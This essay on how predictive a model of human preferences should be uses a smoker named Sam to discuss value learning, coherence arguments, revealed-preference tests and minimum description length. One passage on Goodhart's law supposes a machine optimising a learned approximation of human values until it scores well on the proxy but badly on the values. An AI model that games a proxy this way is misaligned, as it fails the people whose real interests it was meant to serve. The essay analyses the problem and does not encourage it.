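# Choosing how predictive a model of human preferences should be

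## Inferring what people want from what they do

A model of human preferences attributes wants to a person and uses them to explain or predict what the person does. Economists fit such models to purchases to forecast demand. Philosophers ask whether a person's life goes better when the wants attributed to them are satisfied. AI researchers try to build systems that infer from people's behaviour what they want and then help them get it.

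A forecaster cares how often the model correctly predicts a person's next choice. Someone who wants to help that person needs to know which outcomes would be better for them, and may not learn this even from an excellent forecast. Both want a model short enough to state and check. These aims conflict, as a single case can show.

Sam smoked on 90 of the last 100 days, but he says he wants to quit. He has bought nicotine patches and thrown them away. What does Sam want?

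### Preferences as parameters of a model

We can't observe preferences directly. Suppose an observer sees Sam light cigarettes, hears him talk about quitting and finds nicotine patches in the bin. To infer what Sam wants, the observer has to assume a model of how wants produce behaviour. Sam's wants are parameters in that model, which the observer adjusts until the model fits the data. The inferred wants can therefore change with new data, or with a different model fitted to the same data.

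The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "Sam prefers quitting to smoking". It is comparative because it ranks one thing against another, and subjective because it belongs to Sam. A utility function represents a set of preferences as numbers, with a higher number for whatever the person prefers. AI researchers often speak of a reward function, which scores situations and actions by how much the person wants them. A policy specifies what a person does in every situation. In an essay on inferring goals from behaviour, Paul Christiano pictures it as a lookup table that lists what a human would do after any sequence of observations. The table doesn't include what the person wants, which an observer infers to explain the behaviour.

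*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) uses a small example to test how much inferred preferences depend on the model of choice. A simulated person walks through a grid of streets to find lunch. On three outings, the person eats at a donut shop twice and at a vegetarian cafe once, taking a longer route to the cafe that avoids passing a donut shop. One model assumes that people choose what they want, apart from random slips. Under that model, the person prefers donuts, and the cafe visit was a slip.

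Suppose that people discount the future hyperbolically, so that a reward at delay *d* is worth only 1/(1 + *kd*) of its full value, where a higher *k* means steeper discounting. With *k* = 1, $110 tomorrow feels like $55, so the person prefers $100 today. If both sums are delayed by another 30 days, the preference reverses, because $110 at day 31 feels like $3.44 and $100 at day 30 feels like $3.23. Such a person can sincerely plan to wait for the larger reward, then take the smaller one when it is close. If the person discounts this way, the long way round looks like a detour to avoid temptation, and Evans and colleagues calculated a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the cafe, despite having eaten more often at the donut shop.

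Fifty human judges saw the same three outings, and 54% of them picked the cafe, give or take 7 points. This near-even split is weak evidence that the cafe is the right answer, but the experiment is good evidence that the inferred preference can reverse while the data stay the same. The model that ignored temptation also predicted less well, because it could explain the cafe visit only as noise, which made its predictions about future lunches less definite.

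An observer must also determine how steeply people discount the future. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) points out that the discount rate is a free parameter in inverse reinforcement learning, the standard method for inferring a reward function from behaviour, so the researcher has to assume or fit a value before inferring what people want.

### Why Charlie Steiner did not want a finer model

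Charlie Steiner, an independent researcher with a doctorate in condensed matter physics who works on how machines could learn human values, took up the problem in a sequence of posts that began in August 2021. The posts were about Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops tracking what people care about once somebody optimises for it. In an example on LessWrong's *Goodhart's Law* page, a Soviet factory graded by the number of shoes it made soon switched to making large numbers of tiny shoes. The worry for AI is that a machine will learn an approximation of human values, optimise hard for it, and produce results that score well on the approximation but badly on the values.

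Put that way, the worry assumes that each person has a definite set of true values that the approximation could miss. Steiner rejected that assumption. Anyone who wants to extract values from a human must first decide what counts as part of the person, what to do when the person says different things at different times, and how to apply the result to unfamiliar situations. In the closing post, *Goodhart: Endgame*, he went further, arguing that even the exact state of his brain would allow different inferences about what he wants. A critic can reply that true values may exist even if they are hard to find. Either way, whoever builds the machine has to choose a model.

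Steiner argued against always choosing the most detailed model of a person's preferences, using himself as an example. He likes dancing and the taste of sugar, and it is obvious to him that he should not give up dancing to stay at home and eat sugar all day. An observer could describe this as a compromise between two preferences, each belonging to its own rough model of him, or could use a finer and more comprehensive model in which the compromise is itself a single preference. "I don't want to be modeled in the most fine-grained way," Steiner wrote, because he found it unpalatable to conclude that people always want to do exactly what they do, or that "the human wants to follow the laws of physics."

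The second position is right that human bodies obey physical law, but it leaves out what people want, as another of his examples shows. Trainers reward dolphins for each piece of litter they bring out of a pool, and the dolphins learn to tear the litter into smaller pieces. A crude model with a few variables (litter, fish, a clean pool) is enough to show that the trainers wanted something and failed to get it. An atom-by-atom description of the same events would be physically accurate but would not show that anyone had failed to get what they wanted.

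A machine that learned the atomic description and treated it as an account of what people want would know a lot about people but not how to help them. Steiner therefore limited his search to what he called agent-shaped models, which describe a person as having preferences and choosing among available actions based on them. He tried rating these models by predictive usefulness minus complexity, and he thought people's own views on how they should be modelled should also count.

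Christiano had made a related point. He thought that finding a reasonable representation of roughly what a person wants was still a wide-open problem, even for a researcher with the person's complete policy and unlimited computing power. The usual rule that more accurate models are better leads, in his words, to "human mimicry and no farther". A machine that predicted Sam perfectly could imitate him, including his smoking. To do better than Sam by Sam's own standards, it would need to know which of his decisions were mistakes.

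Some researchers doubt that preferences are the right thing to look for. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) challenge three assumptions that they call "preferentist" and describe as dominant in the field: that preferences adequately represent human values, that rationality consists in satisfying preferences, and that AI systems should be aligned with the preferences of one or more humans.

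### The same question in economics and philosophy

Economists faced this problem long before anyone wanted to teach values to a machine. Early in the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto argued that social scientists should use only the order in which people rank goods, since nobody could accurately measure the pleasure people get from them. In 1938 Paul Samuelson went further and proposed defining preferences by choice, without reference to mental states. On that definition, Sam has a revealed preference for smoking. An observer attributes it to him solely because of what he chose from the available options, regardless of what he says about quitting. The proposal was influential, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists have largely not followed it, and most now seem to treat preferences as something in the mind.

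They still tend to use one model for several jobs. The textbook chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* presents a theory of how a rational person would choose, and notes that the same theory can explain how people do choose if we assume they are largely rational. That assumption is in doubt for Sam. Amartya Sen (1977) attacked the practice in *Rational Fools*. He complained that economic theory gives a person a single preference ordering and expects it to reflect his interests, represent his welfare, summarise his idea of what should be done and describe what he actually does. Sen wrote that a person with no use for the differences between these "must be a bit of a fool".

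Philosophers approach the question of what people want through the theory of well-being. If a good life consists in getting what one wants, then how we decide what someone wants matters a great deal. Few philosophers accept that satisfying just any preference is enough, and those who tie well-being to preferences mostly defend some refined version of the view.

### Three things to ask of a model

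Predictive power is how much a model reduces uncertainty about what a person will do, and bits are a convenient unit for it. Someone with no idea whether Sam will smoke tomorrow faces one bit of uncertainty, the same as for a fair coin. Someone who knows only that he smokes nine days in ten faces about 0.47 bits. Knowing how often he smokes therefore reduces uncertainty by about 0.53 bits a day, or 53 bits over the 100 days, compared with 100 bits for a perfect forecast.

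A model's complexity is the length, again in bits, of its shortest full statement in some fixed language, and a simpler model is one with lower complexity. "Sam smokes nine days in ten" is a short statement. A list of the days he smoked is longer, and a description of his nervous system is far longer.

Normative content is what a model implies about which outcomes are better or worse for the person, beyond what the person will do. It is the hardest of the three to measure, and scoring well on the other two does not guarantee it. Evans and colleagues mention a person much like Sam, who smokes every day but regrets smoking and wishes to quit. They warn that a model could predict that person's behavior well and still fail to identify what the person values.

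### Five models of Sam

Each of the following fits Sam's record in some fashion.

In the *physics model*, Sam is a collection of particles, and the only thing he could be said to want is to obey physical law. In the *whatever-he-did model*, Sam wanted to do each thing at the moment he did it, so he wanted to buy the patches and then wanted to throw them away. In the *cigarettes model*, he wants to smoke, and the occasional day without smoking is noise. In the *craving model*, he wants to be healthy but also has a craving that often overrides that desire. In the *human-needs model*, he wants what people generally need, such as health, friendship and knowledge, whether or not he acts that way.

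| Model | Predictive power | Complexity | Normative content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | Highest in principle, useless in practice | Enormous | None |
| Whatever he did | None in advance, perfect in hindsight | Tiny as a slogan, as long as the record once filled in | None |
| Cigarettes | Good on smoking, poor on the patches and the talk of quitting | Low | Smoking is better for him |
| Craving | Good on smoking, fair on the patches and the talk | Moderate | Not smoking is better for him |
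| Human needs | Weak | Low for Sam, though the list of needs may be long | Rich, and not specific to Sam |

These ratings are rough, and several are open to dispute. For instance, the physics model is rated as long even though the laws of physics are short, because a forecast also needs the starting position of everything in and around Sam.

The cigarettes model and the craving model deserve the closest comparison because they make the same prediction about tomorrow but have opposite implications for how to help Sam. Both put the chance that he will smoke at about nine in ten. Yet a friend who hides his lighter helps him if the craving model is right and does him a disservice if the cigarettes model is. The craving model is longer, and unless it can also predict the ten days on which Sam resists the craving, the extra length doesn't help it predict the daily record. The extra length would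 then have to be justified by how well the model accounts for the patches and what Sam says.

The craving model fits how many smokers describe themselves, but the cigarettes model can also explain everything Sam does if he wants a quiet life as well. He might talk about quitting to please his doctor, and might have bought the patches to end an argument at home. In another experiment, Evans and colleagues asked people to explain a single walk to lunch without any background on the walker. Participants offered temptation as an explanation, but false beliefs and plain preferences ranked above it, both among participants and in the formal model. Temptation explains the walk only within a fairly narrow range: the walker must like the cafe enough to set out for it but not enough to get past the donuts. Sam's craving must likewise be strong enough that he gives in on 90 days and weak enough that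 he resists on 10.

Cravings can also be modelled in more than one way. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) uses the example of a person deciding whether to join a gym. Seen from the start, going home is worth 0, joining and then exercising is worth 1, and joining but then going home is worth −1. The best plan is to join and exercise, but a hyperbolic discounter's preferences change over time, and that plan may no longer look best when the exercise is due. Sam's purchase of patches could follow the same pattern. According to the paper, researchers can formalise such a person in several ways. Evans and colleagues distinguish a naive planner, who expects to stick to the plan, from a sophisticated one, who foresees the lapse and arranges things to avoid temptation. A naive Sam buys patches expecting to use them and later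 throws them away. A sophisticated Sam would have foreseen this and perhaps asked someone else to keep the patches for him.

The human-needs model avoids these puzzles, but it has to rely on a substantive account of human goods, a theory that names what is good for people. It also makes no use of Sam's record, so its conclusion about smoking would be the same if he had never bought a patch or mentioned quitting.

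## Attributed wants that fit any behaviour

The physics model and the whatever-he-did model both fit everything Sam does, and neither has any normative content, but only the physics model can predict his behaviour. A physicist with unlimited knowledge and computing power could predict on Sunday night whether Sam will smoke on Monday. Someone using the whatever-he-did model has to wait until Monday is over, then infer whether Sam wanted to smoke from whether he did.

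People might say that either model "explains everything", but only the physicist makes predictions that could be wrong. If she forecasts a cigarette at 8:04 and Sam sleeps until nine, her physics or her measurements were mistaken. The other theorist only accommodates, which means he fits an explanation to events after they have happened, so nothing Sam could do would count against his model.

Suppose we show the physicist and the accommodating theorist 50 days of Sam's record and ask them to predict the next 50. The physicist removes all 50 bits of uncertainty, but the theorist removes none, because he can't say what Sam wanted on a given day until he sees what Sam did that day.

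Steiner found unpalatable the reading that humans want to follow the laws of physics. Its predictions succeed only because of the physics, which is testable. The physicist would make the same predictions without attributing the want to anyone. She could attribute the same want to Sam's lighter, or to the lectern that the philosopher Daniel Dennett jokingly said wanted to stay where it was.

### A utility function for every history

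We can make the whatever-he-did model exact. A history is a complete sequence of a person's actions. Over two days Sam has four possible histories, since he can smoke or abstain on each day. Suppose he smokes on Monday and abstains on Tuesday. We give that history a utility of 1 and the other three a utility of 0, so Sam's behaviour maximises his utility. It would have done so whatever he did, because we would have assigned the 1 to whichever history occurred. The same method works over 100 days, when there are 2^100 possible histories, more than a million trillion trillion.

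This construction matters in AI safety because of coherence arguments, which aim to show that an agent will accept avoidable losses unless it acts as if it were maximising expected utility. Some people took them to imply that a very capable AI system would have to pursue goals. In 2018 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that any behaviour, even a robot's twitching, maximises some utility function, so we can't tell whether an agent has goals from the fact that it maximises one. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, from the research group AI Impacts, likewise argues that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that rates that history above every other.

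Shah's own version scores actions one at a time. The agent earns a point whenever it does what its policy prescribes, given everything that has happened so far. This creates a small technical problem, because an agent can sometimes earn more points in total by breaking its policy. Smoking may shorten Sam's life, so he could break his policy by skipping today's cigarette and live to collect more points later. We fix this by giving him no points on any day after he departs from the policy.

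A reply to Shah, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts the construction and extends it to every object in the universe. Each object perfectly maximises a function that gives 1 to the actual consequences of its behaviour and 0 to any others. But this function doesn't help anyone predict the twitching robot. One program could predict the robot by printing "twitch" over and over. Another could model the whole world and choose whichever behaviour scores highest on the made-up function. The second program would be longer and predict no better, which is also what makes "the lady down the street is a witch; she did it" a bad theory.

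The reply goes on to suggest that a system seems goal-directed to an observer whose best way of predicting it is to treat it as a maximiser. By that standard, Sam does want nicotine. Anyone who attributes this want to him can predict that he'll go out in the rain when he runs out of cigarettes, and would need a far longer explanation to predict it without mentioning wants. Shah answered that many people's best model of their laptop is also that it is pursuing some goal. The objection is fair as long as "best" depends on what a particular observer finds easy. The standard also implies, oddly, that Sam would not seem goal-directed at all to a physicist with unlimited computing power, because she never needs to treat anything as a maximiser.

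### Turning any forecast into wants

A similar trick works on models that predict well. Economists and AI researchers often assume that people choose noisily, taking better options more often but not always the best one. In a standard version, the probability that a person takes action *a* in situation *s* is proportional to exp(β*U*(*s*,*a*)), where *U* is how much the person wants the action and β is how reliably they choose what they want. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always take the action they want most.

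Now take any forecaster that assigns a probability P(*a*|*s*) to each action. It could be a physics simulation, a neural network or a tally of past days. Set

*U*(*s*,*a*) = (1/β) log P(*a*|*s*).

Multiplying by β cancels the 1/β, and the exponential undoes the logarithm, leaving P(*a*|*s*), which already sums to one across the available actions. The noisy chooser therefore takes each action exactly as often as the forecaster predicted. (An action that the forecaster considers impossible gets a utility of minus infinity.) This construction can turn any probabilistic predictor of Sam into a theory of what Sam wants without changing its forecasts.

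With β = 1, the tally of Sam's record gives smoking a score of −0.11 and abstaining a score of −2.30. Raising β to 2 halves both scores but leaves the forecasts the same, so the record doesn't show how strongly Sam wants anything. Researchers face the same ambiguity when they split behaviour into a planner and a reward function.

We could also add 1,000 to both of Sam's scores on rainy days. The forecasts depend only on differences between the scores of actions in the same situation, so we could not detect this change from Sam's behaviour. These wants therefore do not determine whether he is better off on rainy or dry days. They also do not determine whether he is better off in a flat with or without cigarettes, which is what a friend would need to know.

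### Whether these wants can guide a helper

There is a short argument that a want to obey physics can't guide anyone:

1. A want guides a choice only if it ranks some attainable outcome above another.
2. Every attainable outcome obeys the laws of physics.
3. So the want to obey the laws of physics ranks no attainable outcome above another, and guides no choice.

Such a want would not help a friend decide whether to hide Sam's lighter, because the laws of physics hold wherever the lighter is.

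The argument has to use "attainable" in the sense people use when they deliberate. In that sense, an outcome is attainable if it would come about were the friend to take one of the actions she is considering. Hiding the lighter and leaving it on the table both count, even if physics has already settled which she will do. Sam's wish for healthy lungs can rank these outcomes, but his wish to obey physics cannot. In the strictest sense of "attainable", only one outcome is attainable if the laws of physics and the state of the world yesterday allow only one future. No want could then rank that outcome above another, so Sam's wish for healthy lungs would be as idle as his wish to obey physics.

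Another possible objection to the first premise is that people want impossible things and act on those wants. For example, someone may take up running because they want to live forever, even though they can't. The premise allows for this, because someone who wants to live forever normally also prefers living to 90 over living to 70, and both are attainable. Wanting physical law to be obeyed brings no such preference, because all attainable outcomes obey it equally.

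The argument does not apply to the utility function that gives 1 to the actual history and 0 to every other, since that function does rank outcomes, but it is no better as advice. If "the actual history" means whatever ends up happening, including what the friend does, then whatever she does will be best. If it instead means the history that would have unfolded without her, then every intervention lowers the score from 1 to 0, so curing Sam of a disease scores as badly as giving him one.

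The wants built from a forecaster's probabilities also rank actions, by how typical they are. Sam typically smokes, so smoking scores higher than abstaining, and a machine that chose for him by maximising this score would have him smoke every day. Christiano worried that accurate models of people lead only to mimicry, but a mimic of Sam would at least abstain on one day in ten.

Better forecasts don't fix this. Suppose the forecaster becomes perfect and knows which ten days out of 100 Sam will abstain. On those ten days, abstaining scores 0 and smoking scores minus infinity, and the scores are swapped on the other 90. Sam hasn't changed, but his supposed wants have reversed on those ten days, and they now amount to wanting to do whatever he was going to do.

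The scores give even stranger results if a machine uses them to compare situations. In his usual flat, Sam's expected score is 0.9 × (−0.11) + 0.1 × (−2.30), or about −0.33. In a bare locked room, where the forecaster is certain what he will do, his expected score is 0, the highest possible. The machine would favour the locked room because Sam is more predictable there.

Typical behaviour can still be good evidence of what people want. If Sam nearly always orders tea, he probably likes tea. But that inference relies on the assumption that he isn't making a systematic mistake about tea, and the formula fits his behaviour just as well when the assumption is false.

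### Restricting what preferences may be about

These constructions work because they let utility depend on anything, including whole histories or each action in each situation. Economists usually restrict what utility can depend on. Suppose Sam takes a cigarette over a stick of gum nine times in ten, and his utility depends only on the thing he takes. With this restriction, the noisy-choice model can be wrong. If a second, identical cigarette is added, it must have the same utility as the first, so the odds become nine to nine to one, and gum should fall from 10% of his choices to about 5%. That forecast is probably wrong, since a second cigarette gives Sam no new reason to refuse the gum.

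Economists also have a test that doesn't involve noise. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) notes that, without restrictions, the hypothesis that shoppers maximise utility has no testable implications. A constant utility function fits every possible set of purchases, because a shopper who is indifferent between everything might buy anything. The want to obey physics likewise fits all behaviour because it ranks nothing. The paper then requires utility to increase with the quantity of every good, which makes the hypothesis testable.

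A shopper buys rice and lentils by the kilo. On one visit, rice costs $2 and lentils cost $1, and she buys only 2 kg of rice, for $4. On another visit, the prices are reversed, and she buys only 2 kg of lentils, again for $4. On the first visit, she could have bought half a kilo of rice and 2.5 kg of lentils for $3.50. If more of each good is better, that basket is better than 2 kg of lentils, and she chose 2 kg of rice instead of it. So she must prefer 2 kg of rice to 2 kg of lentils. The same reasoning about the other visit shows that she must prefer 2 kg of lentils to 2 kg of rice. No stable utility function that increases in both goods fits her purchases.

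The general rule is the generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. A shopper who buys one basket when another cost no more reveals a preference for the first, and the preference is strict if the second cost less. GARP forbids any chain of revealed preferences that returns to its starting point and contains a strict step. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that purchases satisfy GARP exactly when some continuous, strictly increasing utility function fits them.

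His theorem also turns the test into arithmetic. Write **p**ᵗ for the prices at visit *t* and **x**ᵗ for the basket the shopper buys. Her purchases pass if we can find a number *u*ᵗ for each visit, and a positive number λᵗ, such that for every pair of visits

*u*ˢ ≤ *u*ᵗ + λᵗ **p**ᵗ·(**x**ˢ − **x**ᵗ).

*u* stands for the utility of a basket and λ for the value of an extra dollar at that visit. At each visit, the shopper above bought the basket that cost $2 more than the other, so the inequalities require *u*² ≤ *u*¹ − 2λ¹ and *u*¹ ≤ *u*² − 2λ². Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ¹ + λ²), which is impossible when both λs are positive.

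Some restrictions add no testable content. Economists often assume that utility is concave, which roughly means that people prefer mixtures to extremes. According to the theorem, a concave utility function can fit any purchases that an increasing one can, so no one could use purchases of this kind to distinguish the two hypotheses.

Even a restriction that adds content may add very little. The shopper fails only because she spends more than two-thirds of her money on the more expensive good on both visits. Someone who divided the money at random would do that one time in nine and otherwise pass. *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (Crawford and Tian, 2026) examines how the random shopper's chance of passing changes as the number of goods grows. In its illustration, about 82% of possible choices pass with two goods and about 95% with three. Learning that a shopper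 passed therefore narrows the possibilities by about 0.29 bits with two goods and 0.07 bits with three.

Crawford and Tian proved that, for a fixed number of shopping trips, the share of possible choices that fail the test shrinks exponentially as goods are added, provided that relative prices stay within bounds and keep varying. A contradiction requires the shopper to concentrate her spending on particular goods. With thousands of goods, nearly all the ways to divide a budget spread it thinly, much as nearly all long runs of coin flips come out about half heads. Their simulations, calibrated to supermarket scanner data, suggest that the effect is large in practice. Passing the test is therefore hardly evidence that a real shopper with a full trolley has stable preferences. It is even weaker evidence that she is better off with what she bought, which welfare economists have to assume separately.

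### How finely to describe an outcome

We can still call even the shopper who failed consistent by supposing that she enjoys things more when they are expensive. Cheap rice and expensive rice are then different outcomes for her, so her purchases no longer conflict.

The same move appears in philosophical disputes about transitivity, the requirement that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) discusses an example from John Broome. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because turning down the mountains to stay at home would be cowardly. His preferences run in a circle, yet he doesn't seem irrational. We can remove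 the circle by splitting "home" into two outcomes, staying at home as a coward and staying at home with his honour intact. He then prefers staying at home with honour to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home as a coward.

Herb is choosing between shares in Fiat, Renault and Volkswagen and cares only about his return. He prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, purely because of how he feels about each share when he sees it beside another. If we split "Fiat" into "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen", his preferences are no longer circular either. We can remove any circle this way, so transitivity no longer rules out any pattern of preferences.

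Broome proposed counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Under this rule, Maurice may draw his distinction because cowardice makes an evening at home worse, but Herb may not draw his. The requirement then rules out some behaviour again, but it depends on a normative assumption, meaning an assumption about what people value or what counts as a mistake that behaviour alone cannot establish.

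It is also hard to apply. In a variant that Filipović discusses, Maurice expects to spend his evening at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly having turned down the real mountains. If feeling silly is enough to make two outcomes different, we need to explain why Herb's dislike of seeing Fiat next to Volkswagen is not. To do that, we would already need to know whether the feeling makes the outcome worse.

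James Dreier's *Rational preference* (1996) offers a test that relies more on the person's own attitudes. We can ask Maurice to rank options he could never face together, such as mountaineering and "staying at home when the only alternative was Rome". His answers would show whether he really cares about the difference. Filipović finds the proposed constraints either too permissive or unjustified. He would rather give up the splitting and accept that rules such as transitivity apply only in some domains.

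Sam's nicotine patches raise the same problem, because he paid for them one day and threw them away on another. If the patches were the same outcome on both days, one of those choices needs explaining, and a craving might explain it. If patches on Saturday and patches on Tuesday are different outcomes, he wanted one and not the other. At the finest level of description, no outcome occurs twice, so no choice can contradict another or be a mistake. This gives Steiner a stronger reason than distaste for not wanting to be modelled at that level.

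### Egoism and the free energy principle

Psychological egoists hold that people always act, in the end, for their own benefit. Critics have long complained that this view is empty. If a soldier throws himself on a grenade to save his friends, an egoist may say that he was only doing what he wanted, since he wanted to save them. But if acting on one's own desire makes an act selfish, no act could be unselfish, and the soldier's case is no evidence for or against egoism. Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop and philosopher, pointed out that a person's own desires need not all be about that person.

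Egoists can make a better claim, that the soldier ultimately wanted some benefit for himself, such as avoiding a lifetime of guilt, and saved his friends only as a means to it. This claim could be false. From the early 1980s, the psychologist Daniel Batson ran experiments in which people watched someone apparently receiving electric shocks and could offer to take her place. Some knew they could stop watching if they refused, which was an easier way to relieve their own distress. Those who felt strong empathy tended to help anyway. An egoist can answer that walking away doesn't relieve guilt, and Batson designed further experiments to test that. The dispute continues, but evidence can now bear on it because the egoist has said in advance what people ultimately want.

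Critics make the same complaint about the free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston has developed since the mid-2000s. Roughly, the principle is that anything that keeps itself in existence behaves as if it were minimising surprise. An observation is surprising if it has a low probability under a model of what such a thing typically encounters. Fish typically encounter water, so dry land is surprising for a fish, and a fish that survives acts as if it were avoiding dry land. Researchers who model behaviour this way represent an animal's preferences as probabilities, so that what it prefers to observe is what it expects to observe. This closely resembles the recipe that turned a forecast of Sam into wants, with observations in place of actions.

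The theory that animals minimise surprise also faces a version of the locked-room problem. Critics asked why animals don't then find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Friston and his colleagues replied that animals like us don't expect to live in dark rooms, so we would find one surprising. To critics, this looks like accommodation, because whatever an animal does, a theorist can credit it with expectations that make its behaviour unsurprising.

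Friston accepts that nobody can falsify the principle. He compares it to Hamilton's principle of stationary action, which physicists use to derive equations of motion. They test the particular models they derive from it, not the principle on its own. Similarly, a researcher who fixes a fish's expectations in advance, and specifies how its brain uses them, can turn out to be wrong. This is a reasonable defence, but it means that the content comes from the expectations the researcher chooses, and the principle doesn't determine which to choose. Sam prefers smoking if we take his expectations from his last 100 days, but he should avoid it if we take them from the conditions that keep human bodies alive.

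### Are the values already in the physics?

Someone might accept all this and still deny that the physics model is empty. Sam's craving, his regret and his hope of quitting are all states of his brain, and a complete physical model of Sam includes his brain, so it already contains whatever facts there are about his values. Otherwise, two physically identical Sams in identical worlds could value different things. On this view, the hard part is locating the values in the model.

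The physics model does contain the information, as the objection says, but it implies nothing about which outcomes are better for Sam until someone adds an account of which physical states count as his valuing something. Similarly, a recording of a meeting in Hungarian contains whatever the people there agreed, but a listener who doesn't know Hungarian can't act on it.

Better prediction won't supply that account. The physicist's forecasts are already perfect, so labelling some pattern of neurons "what Sam values" can't improve them. She might train a machine to predict Sam's reports from examples of days on which he said he was satisfied. But the best predictor would take account of everything that produces those reports, including Sam's wish to please his doctor, so the machine would learn when he says he is satisfied rather than when he is.

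A less powerful machine might do better because it can't track every particle and may have to rely on coarser concepts, possibly including "what Sam wants". Researchers might find that concept inside the machine fairly easily. Nobody knows how much computing power a machine would need to predict just as well without it.

The idea of locating Sam's values also assumes that he has a single set of them, which Steiner denied. A complete search of Sam's brain would presumably reveal both a craving for cigarettes and an intention to quit, and each helps predict what he does. His friend would still have to decide whether to help him smoke or quit.

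## Weighing predictive power against complexity

Sam went without cigarettes on ten of his 100 days, and someone who studies those ten days long enough will find something they have in common. Perhaps none of them was a Thursday, or most came after his football team won. A model with enough of these details can fit all 100 days and still be useless for predicting whether he smokes on day 101.

Overfitting means fitting a model to accidents in the data as well as to patterns that will continue. Grünwald illustrates it in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* with points scattered around a curve. Any ten points with different horizontal positions can be joined by a polynomial of degree nine or less, but that polynomial often swings wildly between them and misses new points by a wide margin. A third-degree polynomial that slightly misses the original points tends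 to predict new ones better.

### Description length

In 1978 Jorma Rissanen proposed the minimum description length principle, a way to decide when extra detail is worth having. Spotting a regularity in data makes it possible to describe the data more briefly. For example, a one-line program can print 10,000 digits that repeat 0001, but almost no record of 10,000 coin tosses has a description much shorter than the record itself.

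Suppose Alice wants to send Sam's record to Bob in as few bits as possible. The most direct method, according to *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026), is a two-part code. Alice first sends a model, then sends the data in a code based on that model. She picks the model *H* that minimises the total cost for the data *D*:

total cost = L(*H*) + L(*D*|*H*).

L(*H*) is the number of bits needed to state the model, and L(*D*|*H*) is the number needed to encode the data with its help. If the model gives an event probability *p*, encoding the event takes log₂(1/*p*) bits, so likely events take fewer bits than surprising ones. Adding details to the model can shorten the encoded data, but it lengthens the statement of the model. The method therefore protects against overfitting, as *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) points out, because a detail that fits only a few accidents in the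 data usually takes more bits to state than it saves.

### Two models of Sam's smoking

The simplest model gives Sam a constant 0.9 chance of smoking each day. A day when he smokes then takes 0.152 bits to encode, and a day when he abstains takes 3.32 bits. For 90 days of smoking and 10 of abstaining, the total is 46.9 bits.

Suppose Sam's calendar shows 50 stressful days and 50 calm ones, and he smoked on 49 of the stressful days and 41 of the calm days. A model with a separate rate for each kind of day encodes the stressful days in 7.1 bits and the calm days in 34.0, for a total of 41.1. This saves 5.8 bits, and the pattern is probably real. If stress made no difference, Sam's ten days without smoking would split at least as unevenly as one and nine only about 1.6% of the time.

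But Alice also has to state the model. Suppose the stress model takes 20 more bits to state than the constant one, which is enough to pick out one rule from about a million. Over 100 days it would save only 5.8 bits in the rest of the message, so she should send the constant model. If Sam goes on smoking at the same rates, the saving grows by about 0.058 bits a day, so after about 343 days it passes 20 bits and the stress model gives the shorter message.

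These figures hold only if Bob already has Sam's calendar. If Alice had to send that too, she would need about 100 more bits, because the stress model predicts smoking from stress but doesn't predict stress.

### How more data favours finer models

The stress model's extra description length is fixed, or nearly so, while its benefit grows with every day of data. Any finer model that captures a real pattern will therefore eventually do better than a coarser one, even after a penalty for complexity, provided that the pattern lasts.

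The number of bits needed to describe a model isn't strictly fixed, because with more data it becomes worth stating each of the model's numbers more precisely. Alice could round Sam's rate from 0.9 to 7/8, which takes just three binary digits. The rounding would lengthen her message by only 0.4 bits over 100 days but by 44 bits over 10,000 days, when she would do better to use a few more digits for the rate. Grünwald gives the general rule that each adjustable number takes about ½ log₂ *n* bits to describe for *n* observations. The stress model has one more such number than the constant model. If we take the 20 bits as its extra length at 100 days and let that length grow by this rule, the crossover moves only from day 343 to about day 359, because the extra length grows much more slowly than the number of bits the stress model saves by predicting better.

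More data doesn't help a model that fits only chance variation. Suppose that the day of the week makes no difference to Sam, but a model uses a separate rate for each day anyway. The seven rates will differ by chance, and over 100 days they will save four or five bits on average compared with a single rate. But the six extra numbers take about 20 bits to describe. Over 10,000 days, the average saving would still be only about four bits, and the extra numbers would take about 40.

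Description length therefore separates real patterns from accidents fairly well, but some of the unwanted models of Sam capture real patterns, since his smoking depends on his blood chemistry and the firing of his neurons. Grünwald describes the principle as a strategy of choosing simple models when data are scarce, and denies that it assumes a simple world. He expects the chosen model to become more complex as data accumulate. For example, if a researcher fits polynomials to noisy points on an exponential curve, the method selects polynomials of higher and higher degree as points arrive.

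How long a complexity penalty keeps ruling out a more detailed model depends on how much there is to predict. Over 20,000 days, or about 55 years, a perfect forecast of whether Sam smokes each day would save about 9,400 bits compared with the constant model. If a model takes more than 9,400 extra bits to state, or about 1,200 characters of ordinary text, its predictions on this record alone can't save enough bits to offset its added length. A description of Sam's nervous system would be far longer, so this record could never justify using one.

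But a machine might record everything Sam says and does, and then a more predictive model could shorten Alice's message by far more. It might also record a million smokers. Alice would have to describe what they have in common, such as how nicotine acts on the brain, only once, so even a very long description of it could be worth sending. She would still have to describe the differences between their brains separately, and this would count against using a full physical model.

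### Competent preferences

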